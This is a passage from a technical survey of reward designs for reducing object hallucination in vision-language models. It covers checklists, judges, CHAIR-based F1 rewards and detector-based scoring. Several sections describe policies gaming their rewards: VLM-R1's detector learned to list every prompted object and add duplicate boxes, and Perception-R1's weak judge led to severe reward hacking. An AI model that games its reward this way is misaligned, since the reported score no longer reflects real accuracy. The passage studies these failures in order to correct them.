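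PEARL nevertheless improved answers. Across six benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model averaged 40.1 before training, 44.2 after GRPO and 47.9 after PEARL. On MathVerse, a test of diagram problems, the results table shows 46.4 for GRPO and 50.8 for PEARL, a gain of 4.4 points, although the abstract gives 6.6. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts one at a time, training on the checklist raised the average by 1.6 points. Changing the data filtering and removing the KL penalty added 0.9, and the gate and scaling together added 1.2. Direct practice at reading pictures therefore contributed more than the gate, although the order in which they added the parts could affect the split.

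When GPT-4.1 wrote a longer checklist from a detailed description of the image, its questions covered more of the picture, but the average fell from 47.9 to 45.5. For these problems, facts tied to the question were more useful than extra facts about the scene. This result may not apply to open-ended descriptions, where any part of the picture may matter. GPT-4.1 also supplies the checklist answers, so if it misreads a diagram, the rule will reward the policy for making the same mistake.

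Other methods check the evidence stated in the response. *VisRAG2.0* (2025), which trains models to answer questions from several retrieved images, has the policy write down what it found in each image and compares that record with reference evidence. It rewards the policy for stating that an irrelevant image contains no evidence. When the images don't contain enough information, the correct answer is "insufficient to answer", so that response can earn the full answer reward, an option that Fact-RLHF's correctness term lacks.

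*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) uses only the known answer as reference evidence. The policy describes the image, then tries to answer the question again from its description alone. The description earns a reward if the answer is correct. This favours descriptions that contain the information needed to answer the question, but it doesn't penalise false details that don't affect the answer. A description that simply states the answer could also earn the reward.

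### Distance from the ground truth

Exact matching gives every wrong answer the same reward, but a box that is slightly off shows better perception than one on the other side of the photo. *PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to train models to locate objects and transcribe dense text. It scores boxes by intersection over union and transcriptions by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another.

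PerPO samples 20 responses per prompt, scores them and trains the policy on the ranking. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. For response *i*, let *dᵢ* be its score against the ground truth, with higher meaning closer, and let *Rᵢ* be the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began. The loss is

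$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{d_i>d_j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(R_i-R_j)\big)\Big],\qquad w_{ij}\propto(d_i-d_j)^{\gamma}$$

where the weights for each prompt add up to 1 and γ = 0.5 worked best. Suppose three boxes overlap the correct one by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The pair of best and worst boxes gets 42% of the weight, the 0.6 and 0.1 boxes get 33%, and the two good boxes get 25%. The policy learns most from the large errors but still has a reason to turn a fair box into a good one.

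With 3,000 prompts, PerPO raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one object-location test from 49.3% to 59.6%, compared with 55.1% for DPO. Its effect on hallucination was less clear. On MMHal-Bench, the share of responses with hallucinations rose from 54% to 57% for LLaVA-1.5 and fell from 41% to 37% for LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so each change amounts to three or four responses.

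Zhu and colleagues also claim that PerPO reduces reward hacking that ignores the image, citing its larger advantage over DPO with image input than without. This evidence is hard to interpret because the models trained on gray canvases instead of images also did much better with images at test time. A stronger test would run PerPO itself on gray canvases and measure how much of the improvement remained.

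### Correct labels and an exploitable rule

Shen and colleagues encountered reward hacking that was not caused by faulty labels. Besides the single-box task, they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on object detection. The prompt lists several kinds of object, and the model must draw a labelled box around each listed object that appears in the image. By design, the list includes some objects that are not in the image.

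The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score that combines how many of the model's boxes are right with how many of the real objects it finds, averaged over categories. The official COCO scoring code leaves out categories that have no labeled objects in the image. If a photo contains a dog and a bicycle, and the prompt also asks about an umbrella and a sheep, the reward averages only the dog and bicycle scores. Missing the bicycle therefore lowers the reward, but drawing a box for an umbrella that isn't there does not.

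The policy learned to report every category in the prompt, a clear case of object hallucination. The dataset's labels were sufficient to expose this, but the scoring rule discarded the part needed to do so. The policy's outputs also filled up with duplicate boxes and still received fairly high rewards. Under a related score, AP50, responses grew much longer, especially without a KL penalty.

Shen and colleagues kept mAP and multiplied it by a factor for excess boxes:

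$$r=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\text{number of correct boxes in the labels}}{\text{number of boxes predicted}}\right)\times\text{mAP}$$

If the policy finds the dog and the bicycle but adds six more boxes, the factor is 2/8 and the reward falls by three quarters. Fact-RLHF's length term penalizes every token regardless of the photo, whereas this factor allows as many boxes as there are labelled objects, so a photo with ten labelled objects can have ten boxes without a penalty.

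| Training reward | mAP on filtered COCO | Precision | Recall | Score on OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

With the original reward, the model scored worse after training than before on both detection tests, COCO and OVDEval. The COCO test queried the model on all 80 categories and counted the false detections that the training reward had not penalized, while OVDEval includes deliberately misleading descriptions. With the new factor, the model improved on every measure in the table, although the text of *VLM-R1* gives the final precision as 57.6, where the table gives 67.3. Shen and colleagues also report that the model began to reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes.

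They warn that the factor can make a model too cautious. In the 32-billion-parameter version, precision rose by almost 17 points, but recall, the share of real objects the model found, rose by only one. The formula also leaves some invented objects unpenalized. If the policy finds the dog, misses the bicycle and adds an umbrella, it has predicted two boxes for two real objects, so the factor stays at 1. The umbrella doesn't count towards mAP, so the reward is the same as for finding the dog alone.

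## Judges that compare a response with a reference description

Exact matching works when the correct answer is a word, a number or a bounding box. A free-form description can be correct in many different wordings, so the scorer has to compare meanings. Developers often use a language model to compare the response with a reference text, and the model may not receive the image. The reward model in LLaVA-RLHF learned this comparison from preference pairs, whereas most of these judges can make it without being trained specifically for it.

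### Contradicted, supported and unmentioned claims

Suppose the reference is "A black motorcycle is parked beside a road" and the response is "A red motorcycle with a leather seat is parked beside a road". A careful judge would reward the location, which matches the reference, and penalise the colour, which contradicts it. It would treat the leather seat as unknown because the reference doesn't mention the seat.

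The reward still needs a number for the seat, and the choice of number matters most for invented objects, because captions describe what is in a photo and seldom list what isn't. If the policy mentions a helmet that isn't there, most captions will neither support nor contradict it.

Suppose an object is in the photo with probability *q*, and the reference mentions a share *m* of the objects that are there. A supported claim earns 1 point. If an unmentioned claim counts as false and loses 1 point, naming the object earns on average

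$$mq-(1-mq)=2mq-1$$

If an unmentioned claim counts as harmless and earns 0, the average is *mq*.

Under the strict rule with *m* = 0.8, naming an object raises the average reward only if *q* is above 0.625. With *m* at 0.5 or below, naming an object never raises the average reward, even if the object is in plain view, so the policy learns to say little beyond what captions usually include. Under the harmless rule, naming an object never lowers the average reward, so the policy has no reason to leave out an object that is probably absent.

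Neither rule distinguishes true claims from false ones when the reference doesn't mention them. Training can make such claims more or less frequent, but their accuracy can improve only through generalization from claims that the reference confirms or contradicts.

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, give evidence of how often the strict rule goes wrong. Their benchmark, OpenCHAIR, has about 5,000 images generated from written captions. To test a captioning model, they give the language model Llama-2 the original caption and ask whether an image with that caption contains each object the captioning model named. They count an object as a hallucination if Llama-2 answers no.

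Ben-Kish and colleagues checked Llama-2's decisions in the OpenCHAIR test by hand, for 428 objects from each of four captioning models. Llama-2 caught 197 of the 199 hallucinations, but it also rejected 167 objects that were in the images, so nearly half of its rejections were wrong. The researchers attribute such errors to the reference captions, which leave out some of what the images show. OpenCHAIR is a test, but a reward built the same way would penalise the policy for correctly mentioning those 167 objects.

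### MOCHa's contradiction score

For training, Ben-Kish and colleagues chose a more lenient score. Their method, MOCHa, fine-tunes models that write one-sentence captions. The judge receives the generated caption and the COCO reference captions for the same photo, but not the photo. It takes no prompt because it is a classifier, a version of the language model BART trained to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither.

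If *p* is the probability that the generated caption contradicts a reference, the fidelity reward is 1 − 2*p*, averaged over the references. A caption with the wrong colour might have a *p* of 0.95 and score −0.9, while "a vehicle near a road" might have a *p* of 0.02 and score 0.96, so vague captions are the safest under this term alone. Mentioning a leather seat that the references leave out would lower the score only a little, because the reward penalises only contradiction.

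MOCHa therefore adds a term for adequacy, meaning enough detail to describe the image. BERTScore measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning, and its F1 version falls both when the caption omits content from the reference and when it adds content of its own. With *b* for this score, rescaled to run from about −1 to 1, the full reward for a caption *y* of image *I* is

$$r=\alpha(1-2p)+(1-\alpha)\,b-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid I)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid I)}$$

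The last term is the KL penalty, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. An unmentioned detail can still lower *b*, but by the same amount whether it is true or invented.

Ben-Kish and colleagues trained the models with PPO, sampling ten captions for each image and subtracting the image's average reward from each score. They froze the image encoders, so training could change only how a model described the information its encoder extracted. The table shows results for BLIP-Large, one of the captioning models, on COCO test photos. CHAIR-s is the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the photo, and CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches the references.

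| Reward | Contradiction probability | CHAIR-s | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.244 | 3.5 | 138.4 |
| Full reward | 0.206 | 3.1 | 139.6 |
| Without the contradiction term | 0.249 | 4.4 | 142.3 |
| Without the adequacy term | 0.174 | 2.3 | 132.9 |
| Without the KL penalty | 0.135 | 1.9 | 98.9 |

The full reward reduced hallucination without making the captions less like the references, but the improvement was small. The drop in CHAIR-s means that about 20 fewer captions, out of 5,000 test photos, mentioned an object that wasn't there. The hallucination rate on OpenCHAIR fell from 19.2% to 18.3%. For BLIP-2, a stronger model, CHAIR-s fell from 2.6 to 2.3 and CIDEr stayed at 144.3.

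When Ben-Kish and colleagues removed the contradiction term, the captions matched the references more closely but contained more hallucinations than before training. A caption can share most of its wording with a reference and still add an object that isn't there, so measuring similarity to a true description does not reliably detect contradictions.

Removing the KL penalty gave the lowest hallucination figures in the table but much worse captions. The model described a painting of oranges and a pitcher as "a painting of some items". That caption contains no hallucination, so CHAIR cannot detect the problem. The reward still included the adequacy term, with the same weight as the contradiction term, but this did not stop the captions from becoming vague. The KL penalty would have lowered the reward for such captions, because the starting model rarely wrote them.

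### Captions in place of a video

A judge that scores answers from video is slow and expensive because it has to process several frames for each one. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) gave the judge a detailed caption instead of the frames. They used the judge's scores to train LLaVA-Hound, a model that answers questions about videos.

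GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote captions for 900,000 videos, using ten frames from each. ChatGPT then wrote questions and reference answers from some of the captions. For each of 20,000 of these questions, the fine-tuned model generated six answers based on the video.

ChatGPT wrote a short explanation and then scored each answer from 1 to 5. Its prompt contained the caption, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, with instructions to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Accuracy was to be judged relative to the reference answer, but the prompt had no rule for details found in neither the reference answer nor the caption, so their effect on the score depended on ChatGPT's default behavior.

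Zhang and colleagues used the scores to build preference pairs for DPO, not as a reward during reinforcement learning. For each question, they paired a random answer that scored at least 3 with a random one that scored below 3, and dropped questions whose answers were all on the same side of that threshold. This gave about 17,000 pairs, and the scoring cost less than $20. The judge scored only answers written before DPO began, so the policy could learn the judge's biases from those pairs but could not find new ones by having more answers scored.

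DPO raised average accuracy on three video question-answering benchmarks from 62.7% to 70.8%. ChatGPT also graded these tests, and the accuracies varied by several points depending on the ChatGPT version, but DPO helped under all three versions that Zhang and colleagues tried.

A further comparison suggests that ranking the model's own answers was useful. One variant used no judge and always treated the reference answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected. On new questions written from captions, this variant lowered average accuracy from 66.1% to 62.8%, while DPO on pairs judged by ChatGPT raised it to 75.5%.

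Zhang and colleagues trained the policy to prefer passing answers to failing ones, but their selection of training pairs did not favour a 5 over a 3. This may have limited what the policy learned. On new questions about videos from MSVD, one of the benchmarks, they counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 3. The share of correct answers rose from 67.0% to 73.6%, but the mean score rose only from 3.09 to 3.12. Raising an extra 6.6% of answers by at least one point each would have raised the mean by at least 0.066, so the scores of some other answers must have fallen.

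#### Agreement with a judge that saw the frames

To check the caption-based scores, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V score a sample of answers using the video frames but not the caption or the reference answer. The sample began with 600 videos, each with one question and two answers, one of which ChatGPT had preferred. The software that served GPT-4V filtered out some requests, leaving 490 videos.

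The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, so one judge's scores accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the other's. GPT-4V also gave higher scores, averaging 3.5 against ChatGPT's 2.9. When neither judge called a tie, the two preferred the same answer just over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues describe this as cautious support for their method.

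Both judges depended on GPT-4V's reading of the frames, since GPT-4V had also written the captions. If it mistook a duck for a goose both when captioning and when judging, both judges would accept "goose" as correct. But GPT-4V had no reference answer when it judged, so some disagreements may be its mistakes and not ChatGPT's. Human scores for the same answers would have shown which judge was more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues do not report any.

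#### A judge that writes its own reference

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, describe VLM-RLAIF, a method in which the fine-tuned video model itself acts as the judge. It divides the video into clips of up to 20 frames and writes a detailed description of each. It then receives the joined descriptions along with the video, the question and two answers, and chooses the better answer under a set of written rules.

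These choices provided 40,000 preference pairs for training a reward model, which then scored the policy's responses during PPO. Ahn and colleagues list the prompt and the response as the reward model's text inputs, so the descriptions appear to have influenced the preference labels but not the scoring. Fact-RLHF, by contrast, supplies the captions at both stages.

The table gives results on a benchmark that rates a model's written answers about videos. GPT-4V scores 3.85 for correctness on the same benchmark.

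| Training | Correctness | Detail | Understanding of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.28 |
| Reinforcement learning, no descriptions | 3.26 | 3.11 | 2.78 |
| With a description of the whole video | 3.44 | 3.20 | 2.97 |
| With descriptions of three clips | 3.63 | 3.25 | 3.23 |

More than half of the improvement in correctness came without any descriptions. Adding descriptions helped further. They contained no information from outside the model, so they probably helped because the model examined the video one short piece at a time before judging.

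The policy also started from the model that wrote the descriptions, so if that model misses a person in the video, the person may be absent from both the description and the preferred answer. Ahn and colleagues do not report how often the judge's choices matched those of people or of a separate model that saw the frames. The evidence for the judge's accuracy is therefore indirect and comes from the policy's better results on the benchmarks.

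### Facts that the reasoning should contain

A reference can also list the facts needed to solve a problem. In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such lists to reward a policy for reading geometry diagrams correctly. They had found little sign that training on accuracy alone improved perception. They examined 50 wrong answers from a trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, and attributed 78% to errors in reading the image.

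Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problems in Geometry3K, and only the solutions with correct answers were kept. A text-only Qwen model then extracted short visual facts from each solution, such as the length of a side or two lines meeting at a right angle. This produced 1,442 problems with lists of facts, and 96% of the facts were accurate in a manual check.

During training, a text-only judge receives the policy's response and answers yes or no for each fact, according to whether the response reflects it accurately. If a problem has *k* facts and *oⱼ* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the perception reward is

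$$r_v=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}o_j$$

Xiao and colleagues add this to rewards for the answer and the format, and train with GRPO.

The formula measures the fraction of reference facts that appear in the response, not how many of the response's claims are true. With four reference facts, a response that states three of them earns 0.75, even if it also invents a circle, two angles and a parallel line. Leaving out a fact lowers the score as much as contradicting it. The answer reward discourages inventions that lead to a wrong answer, but neither reward penalizes the others. A longer response also has more chances to include each fact. Training with the perception reward made responses more repetitive, and Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for repeated phrases.

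They tested the trained models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general visual reasoning. Averaging their published results gives this comparison:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 50.6 |
| Repetition penalty added | 51.7 |
| Perception reward added | 51.6 |
| Both added (Perception-R1) | 53.0 |
| A larger vision-language model as the reward model | 51.0 |

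The perception reward added 1.0 to 1.4 points, depending on whether the repetition penalty was also used. The penalty, which uses no facts about the image, added about as much. Comparing Perception-R1 only with ordinary GRPO would therefore overstate how much the facts about the image helped.

The last row is a useful comparison because its scorer could see the diagram but had no list of facts. Xiao and colleagues attribute its weaker result to reward hacking. The two scorers also used different judge models and scoring methods, so we can't attribute the two-point gap to the facts alone.

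A separate hand check of 50 MathVista problems supports some improvement in perception. After Perception-R1 training, perception improved on ten problems and worsened on two. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With accuracy-only training (ordinary GRPO), the split was four to two. Six changed problems are too few to show that GRPO fails to improve perception, although PEARL's error counts also point to that conclusion.

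#### A small weight and a weak judge

Changing the weight of the perception reward from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to the results. GRPO's normalisation helps explain this. If two responses have the same answer and format rewards, but one contains three of four facts and the other contains two, the first gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1 at any positive weight. The perception reward can therefore separate two correct solutions that an answer checker would score the same, but it favours the one that states more of the listed facts, even if it also includes a false detail.

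The judge's ability mattered much more. With a seven-billion-parameter text model as judge, the trained policy scored 46.1% on MathVerse, below the untrained model's 47.4%. The perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as severe reward hacking. The lists of facts were the same as before, so the failure came from checking the responses against them. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of reward hacking that a reward from an AI judge reflects that judge's blind spots and preferences about wording. A judge with a reference text does not need to read the image, but it still has to recognise whether a long piece of reasoning agrees with the text.

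### Checklists and claim-by-claim comparison

Perception-R1's list of facts is a checklist for one image. A developer could write a similar rubric from a reference caption. For the black motorcycle, one item might award a point for saying that it is parked, and another might deduct a point for giving it a different colour. The second item penalises contradictions, which Perception-R1's formula does not do. Neither item covers the leather seat, so the rubric still needs a rule for claims that the caption neither confirms nor contradicts.

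Some methods use questions or cues as the checklist. CapRL, which *Seeing with You* (2026) describes among related work, gives the policy's caption to a language model that cannot see the image, and rewards captions that help it answer questions. As with the self-rewarding method that tests a policy's own descriptions, an invented detail such as a helmet lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. *VTPerception-R1* (2025) rewards responses for including key visual cues and details from the text of the problem. It also rewards reasoning that stays consistent with that evidence, which addresses invented details more directly than counting included facts.

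*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares the policy's caption with a reference claim by claim, and tests two ways of turning the differences into a reward. The relative reward scores the caption's errors and omissions relative to the reference. It produced the longest captions, with few missing facts. The "actor-only" reward focuses on errors in the policy's own caption. It steadily reduced hallucinations without a large increase in missing facts, but its captions were more conservative.

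Rewards that gave each caption a single overall score rose quickly in training while the captions became much shorter, and the shortening was worst when the judge had no reference. As with MOCHa's vague captions, the score rose as the captions lost detail. The claim-by-claim rewards rose more slowly and kept the captions longer, which suggests that counting omissions and inventions separately makes it harder for a policy to score well by leaving out detail.

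## Rewards that check mentioned objects against labels or a detector

A scorer can check only which objects a response names, which avoids much of the difficulty of comparing two descriptions. It compares those objects with a list of what is in the photo, which can come from human labels or from an object detector, a network that finds and names objects in images.

### From a caption to a score

A program picks out the object words in the response and looks up the photo's object list. It then matches the words to the list, treating synonyms as the same object, and computes a score from the matches.

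The best-known score of this kind is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It covers only the 80 kinds of object that COCO's annotators outlined in the photos. The program makes each word of a caption singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately, so "hot dog" does not count as a dog.

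Rohrbach and colleagues built each photo's object list from both the annotators' object outlines and the human captions, because either source alone made hallucination look more common than it was. COCO has a category for dining tables but not for coffee tables, so a caption that correctly mentions a table could look wrong when checked only against the outlines. The human captions often leave out objects that annotators had outlined.

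CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR-i}=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR-s}=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one example, a captioning model describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is hallucinated, so CHAIR-i is 0.33, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated for CHAIR-s. Its CIDEr similarity score is still higher than that of another model's caption that leaves out the bench (0.87 versus 0.54).

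Training on CIDEr can make hallucination worse. Using it as the reward for the TopDown captioning model raised the model's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised its CHAIR-s from 8.4% to 13.6%.

CHAIR-s also depends heavily on length, because a caption fails if it names even one false object. If each mention independently has a 5% chance of being false, 14% of captions that name three objects will fail, and 40% of those that name ten. This matters for current models, which write much longer descriptions than the models of 2018. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies both versions of CHAIR to descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

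### Why the reward also has to count omissions

*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of check into a reward. The simplest choice would be the caption's precision, 1 − CHAIR-i, which is the share of mentioned objects that are really in the photo. But a policy can raise its precision by naming only the one or two objects it is most confident about.

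Nguyen and colleagues therefore combined precision with recall, the share of the photo's objects that the caption mentions, also called coverage. Suppose a caption names *n* objects, *c* of them correctly, and the photo's list has *m* objects. Precision is *c*/*n*, recall is *c*/*m*, and the reward is their F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2c}{n+m}$$

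The table compares the two rewards for a photo with five objects.

| Objects in the caption | 1 − CHAIR-i | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two real, none invented | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Three real, none invented | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Four real, one invented | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five real, two invented | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The first reward gives higher scores to the two short captions, while F1 gives its highest score to the caption with the most invented objects. F1 penalises an invented object as much as an omitted one, so naming two more real objects can make up for two invented ones.

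The formula also shows when guessing pays. Suppose the policy could add an object that has probability *q* of being in the photo. The mention raises the average F1 if

$$\frac{2(c+q)}{n+m+1}>\frac{2c}{n+m},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>\frac{c}{n+m}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

A policy with an F1 of 0.8 therefore raises its expected reward by naming any object with more than a 40% chance of being there, even one that is probably absent. Under 1 − CHAIR-i, the chance would have to exceed the caption's current precision to raise the expected reward, so adding an uncertain object to a caption with no errors could only lower it.

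Penalizing invented and omitted objects equally may not match what users want. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a captioning contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than specific detail, and a study in which visually impaired people differed over which they preferred. A developer could give precision more weight than recall. The model would then need to be more confident that an object is present before mentioning it would raise the expected reward.

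### Results on COCO and Visual Genome

Nguyen and colleagues worked with InstructBLIP, a vision-language model built on Vicuna-7B. They left its weights unchanged and used PPO to train only a soft prompt, 20 vectors placed before the instruction. Training could therefore change what the model wrote about photos, but not how it encoded them. The object lists in these runs came from dataset labels.

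The table gives results on COCO test photos, in percent. The method in the "written instructions" row used no training. It added sentences telling the model, for example, to describe only what is clearly visible.

| Method | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| Written instructions | 20.9 | 45.1 | 63.1 |
| Training on 1 − CHAIR-i | 6.3 | 14.4 | 20.6 |
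| Training on F1 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 70.2 |

The policy trained on 1 − CHAIR-i has the lowest hallucination figures, but it mentions only about a fifth of the objects in the photos. Someone comparing the two trained policies by CHAIR alone would choose this one, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall.

Judging roughly from the averages, for every ten objects in the photos, the starting model named about seven and invented between two and three more. After training on F1, it still named about seven but invented about one for every twenty objects in the photos. After training on 1 − CHAIR-i, it invented even fewer but named only about two in ten. The soft prompt removed most of the false objects without changing the network's vision, which suggests that InstructBLIP already had much of the information needed to tell real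 objects from invented ones.

The drop in CHAIR-s is 41 percentage points, or 70% of the starting rate, though Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a 41% reduction. In the experiment comparing the two rewards, they report slightly higher figures for the starting model, 27.1 for CHAIR-i and 60.9 for CHAIR-s, but this hardly affects the comparison. The same method lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-s from 62.7% to 22.2%.

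Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method on Visual Genome, a dataset with more labelled objects per photo. They used CCEval, a version of CHAIR that extracts object names with a language model and so isn't limited to COCO's categories. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 72.0% to 43.0%, and the share of false objects fell from 22.3% to 15.6%. They do not report coverage for this test, so part of the improvement could come from naming fewer objects.

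#### Shorter captions and a shared measure

The average caption also shrank from 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the loss of redundant or invented details. The nearly unchanged coverage supports them for COCO's 80 object categories, but it doesn't measure whether the policy also dropped true remarks about colours, positions or unlisted objects. Similarity to COCO's human captions rose slightly, but those captions are single sentences that omit most such details, so dropping them would hardly change the similarity scores.

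Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding BERTScore and METEOR, which measure similarity to the human captions, to the reward. BERTScore rose from 86.9 to 92.4, and CHAIR-i stayed almost the same, at 6.9. They gave METEOR a small weight because it can favour short captions when the references are short. They report neither coverage nor length for this version, so the higher similarity could come from better descriptions or just from shorter ones.

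Another limit of all the main results is that the test closely resembles the reward. On COCO, both check objects from the same 80 categories, and CHAIR-i is one minus the precision used in the reward. The test photos are new, so the improvement is not memorisation, but the test misses any type of error that the reward misses. On Visual Genome, the object lists for the reward followed CCEval's procedure, and CCEval was also the test. Each result also comes from a single training run.

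### When a detector supplies the list

Because most photos have no object labels, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the COCO training with object lists from two detectors, YOLOv8x and YOLOv11x, keeping only detections with confidence above 0.7. The table gives each detector's accuracy as mAP, the detection score that VLM-R1 used as a reward.

| Source of the object list | Detector's mAP | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s |
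|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 25.8 | 59.1 |
| YOLOv8x | 53.9 | 7.8 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv11x | 54.7 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| COCO labels | – | 6.8 | 17.8 |

Rewards based on the two detectors reduced CHAIR-s by 81% and 89% as much as rewards based on the labels. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that more accurate detection leads directly to less hallucination. This is plausible, but comparing the two detectors gives only weak evidence for it. Their accuracy differs by less than one point, they tie on CHAIR-i, and each was used in only one training run. Nguyen and colleagues also do not report coverage for these runs.

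The conditions favoured the detectors. Both had been trained on COCO's labels, so the categories and kinds of photos were familiar, and some of the same photos may have been in their training data. Medical scans or pictures of factory equipment would be much harder for them.

A detector's errors change what the policy learns. Suppose a photo has five objects, and a caption correctly names four of them, including a bicycle. Scored against a complete list of the objects, the caption has an F1 of 0.89. If the detector misses the bicycle, the F1 falls to 0.75. The policy could raise it to 0.86 by leaving the bicycle out, so training would discourage a true statement.

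A false detection has the opposite effect and raises the reward for a hallucination. If the detector wrongly detects an umbrella, the caption with four real objects scores 0.80, and mentioning the umbrella raises the score to 0.91.

Random detector errors partly average out over many photos, but systematic ones do not. If a detector often misses small or partly hidden objects, the policy will learn to leave them out. If it regularly mistakes statues for people, a policy that makes the same mistake will be rewarded for it. Raising the detector's confidence threshold prevents some false detections but causes more misses.

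### Detectors that look for the objects a response names

An open-vocabulary detector takes an object's name as text and looks for that object in the image, so it can check for objects beyond COCO's 80 categories, such as a helmet or a chairlift. Two methods give the detector the nouns from a response and treat any object it doesn't find as a hallucination.

Using an open-vocabulary detector to look for the objects a response mentions checks more of the response than a fixed list does, but it measures only precision because it doesn't detect objects the response left out. Nguyen and colleagues can calculate recall because YOLO checks every photo for all 80 of its categories. A scorer could also measure recall with an open-vocabulary detector by prompting it with a long list of likely objects, though each extra name is another chance for a false detection.

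#### ViGoR

In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) combined an open-vocabulary detector with a learned reward model. They had LLaVA write five descriptions of each of about 25,600 photos. A program extracted the nouns and passed them to the detector, Grounding DINO. Objects it found earned points, and those it did not find incurred a penalty.

The learned reward model covered errors that the detector could not check. Fifteen annotators marked wrong attributes, relationships and locations, as well as invented objects, sentence by sentence in 15,440 descriptions. The reward model started from LLaVA and was trained to judge the last sentence of a passage from the image and the text so far. It received no object list, so only the detector supplied outside facts.

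Yan and colleagues scaled the penalties from the two sources, added them, and chose the description with the smallest total. Positive scores only broke ties. They then deleted any sentence that mentioned an object judged to be absent, and fine-tuned LLaVA on the remaining text. The model only imitates the selected descriptions, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but the selection uses the same kind of score.

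GPT-4V ranked four models' descriptions of 300 COCO photos, with 1 being the best rank. The models were the original LLaVA and the three versions in the table.

| Scorer used in training | Hallucination | Attributes | Relationships | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 2.26 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.06 |
| Learned reward model only | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.49 | 2.96 |
| Both | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.97 |

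The combination of the detector and the learned reward model ranked best on every criterion. Surprisingly, the detector alone beat the learned reward model on attributes and relationships, which a detector cannot check. Each version's ranks are nearly the same for hallucination, attributes and relationships, so GPT-4V may have applied one overall judgment to all three. If so, the table supports using both scorers but does not show which errors each one corrected.

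The combined version also ranked best for detail, even though selecting the smallest penalty would seem to favour sparse descriptions, as 1 − CHAIR-i does. One likely reason is that the policy could only imitate one of five existing descriptions, all written in response to requests for detail. With reinforcement learning, it could have kept shortening its descriptions as long as that raised the score.

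Yan and colleagues also compared sentence-level scores with a reward model that marked a whole description as bad if any sentence had an error. On MME, a broad test of vision-language models, LLaVA scored 960 before training, 1,027 with whole-description scores and 1,309 with sentence-level scores. The last figure equals the score of the complete method, so the detector may have contributed to it. Whole-description scores still have the same weakness as CHAIR-s, because most long descriptions contain at least one error and so receive the same mark.

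#### Two detectors and sentence-level pairs

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes SENTINEL, a method that reduces detector errors by using two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World. The model writes several versions of the next sentence in a description. A parser extracts the objects, so "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" yields a cat, a chair and a table. Both detectors then check the image for each object.

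SENTINEL treats an object as real if both detectors find it, treats it as hallucinated if neither does, and ignores it if they disagree. Each training pair consists of a preferred sentence with only real objects and a rejected sentence with a hallucinated object. SENTINEL then adds a preferred sentence to the description and repeats the process for the next sentence. The policy learns from the pairs through DPO.

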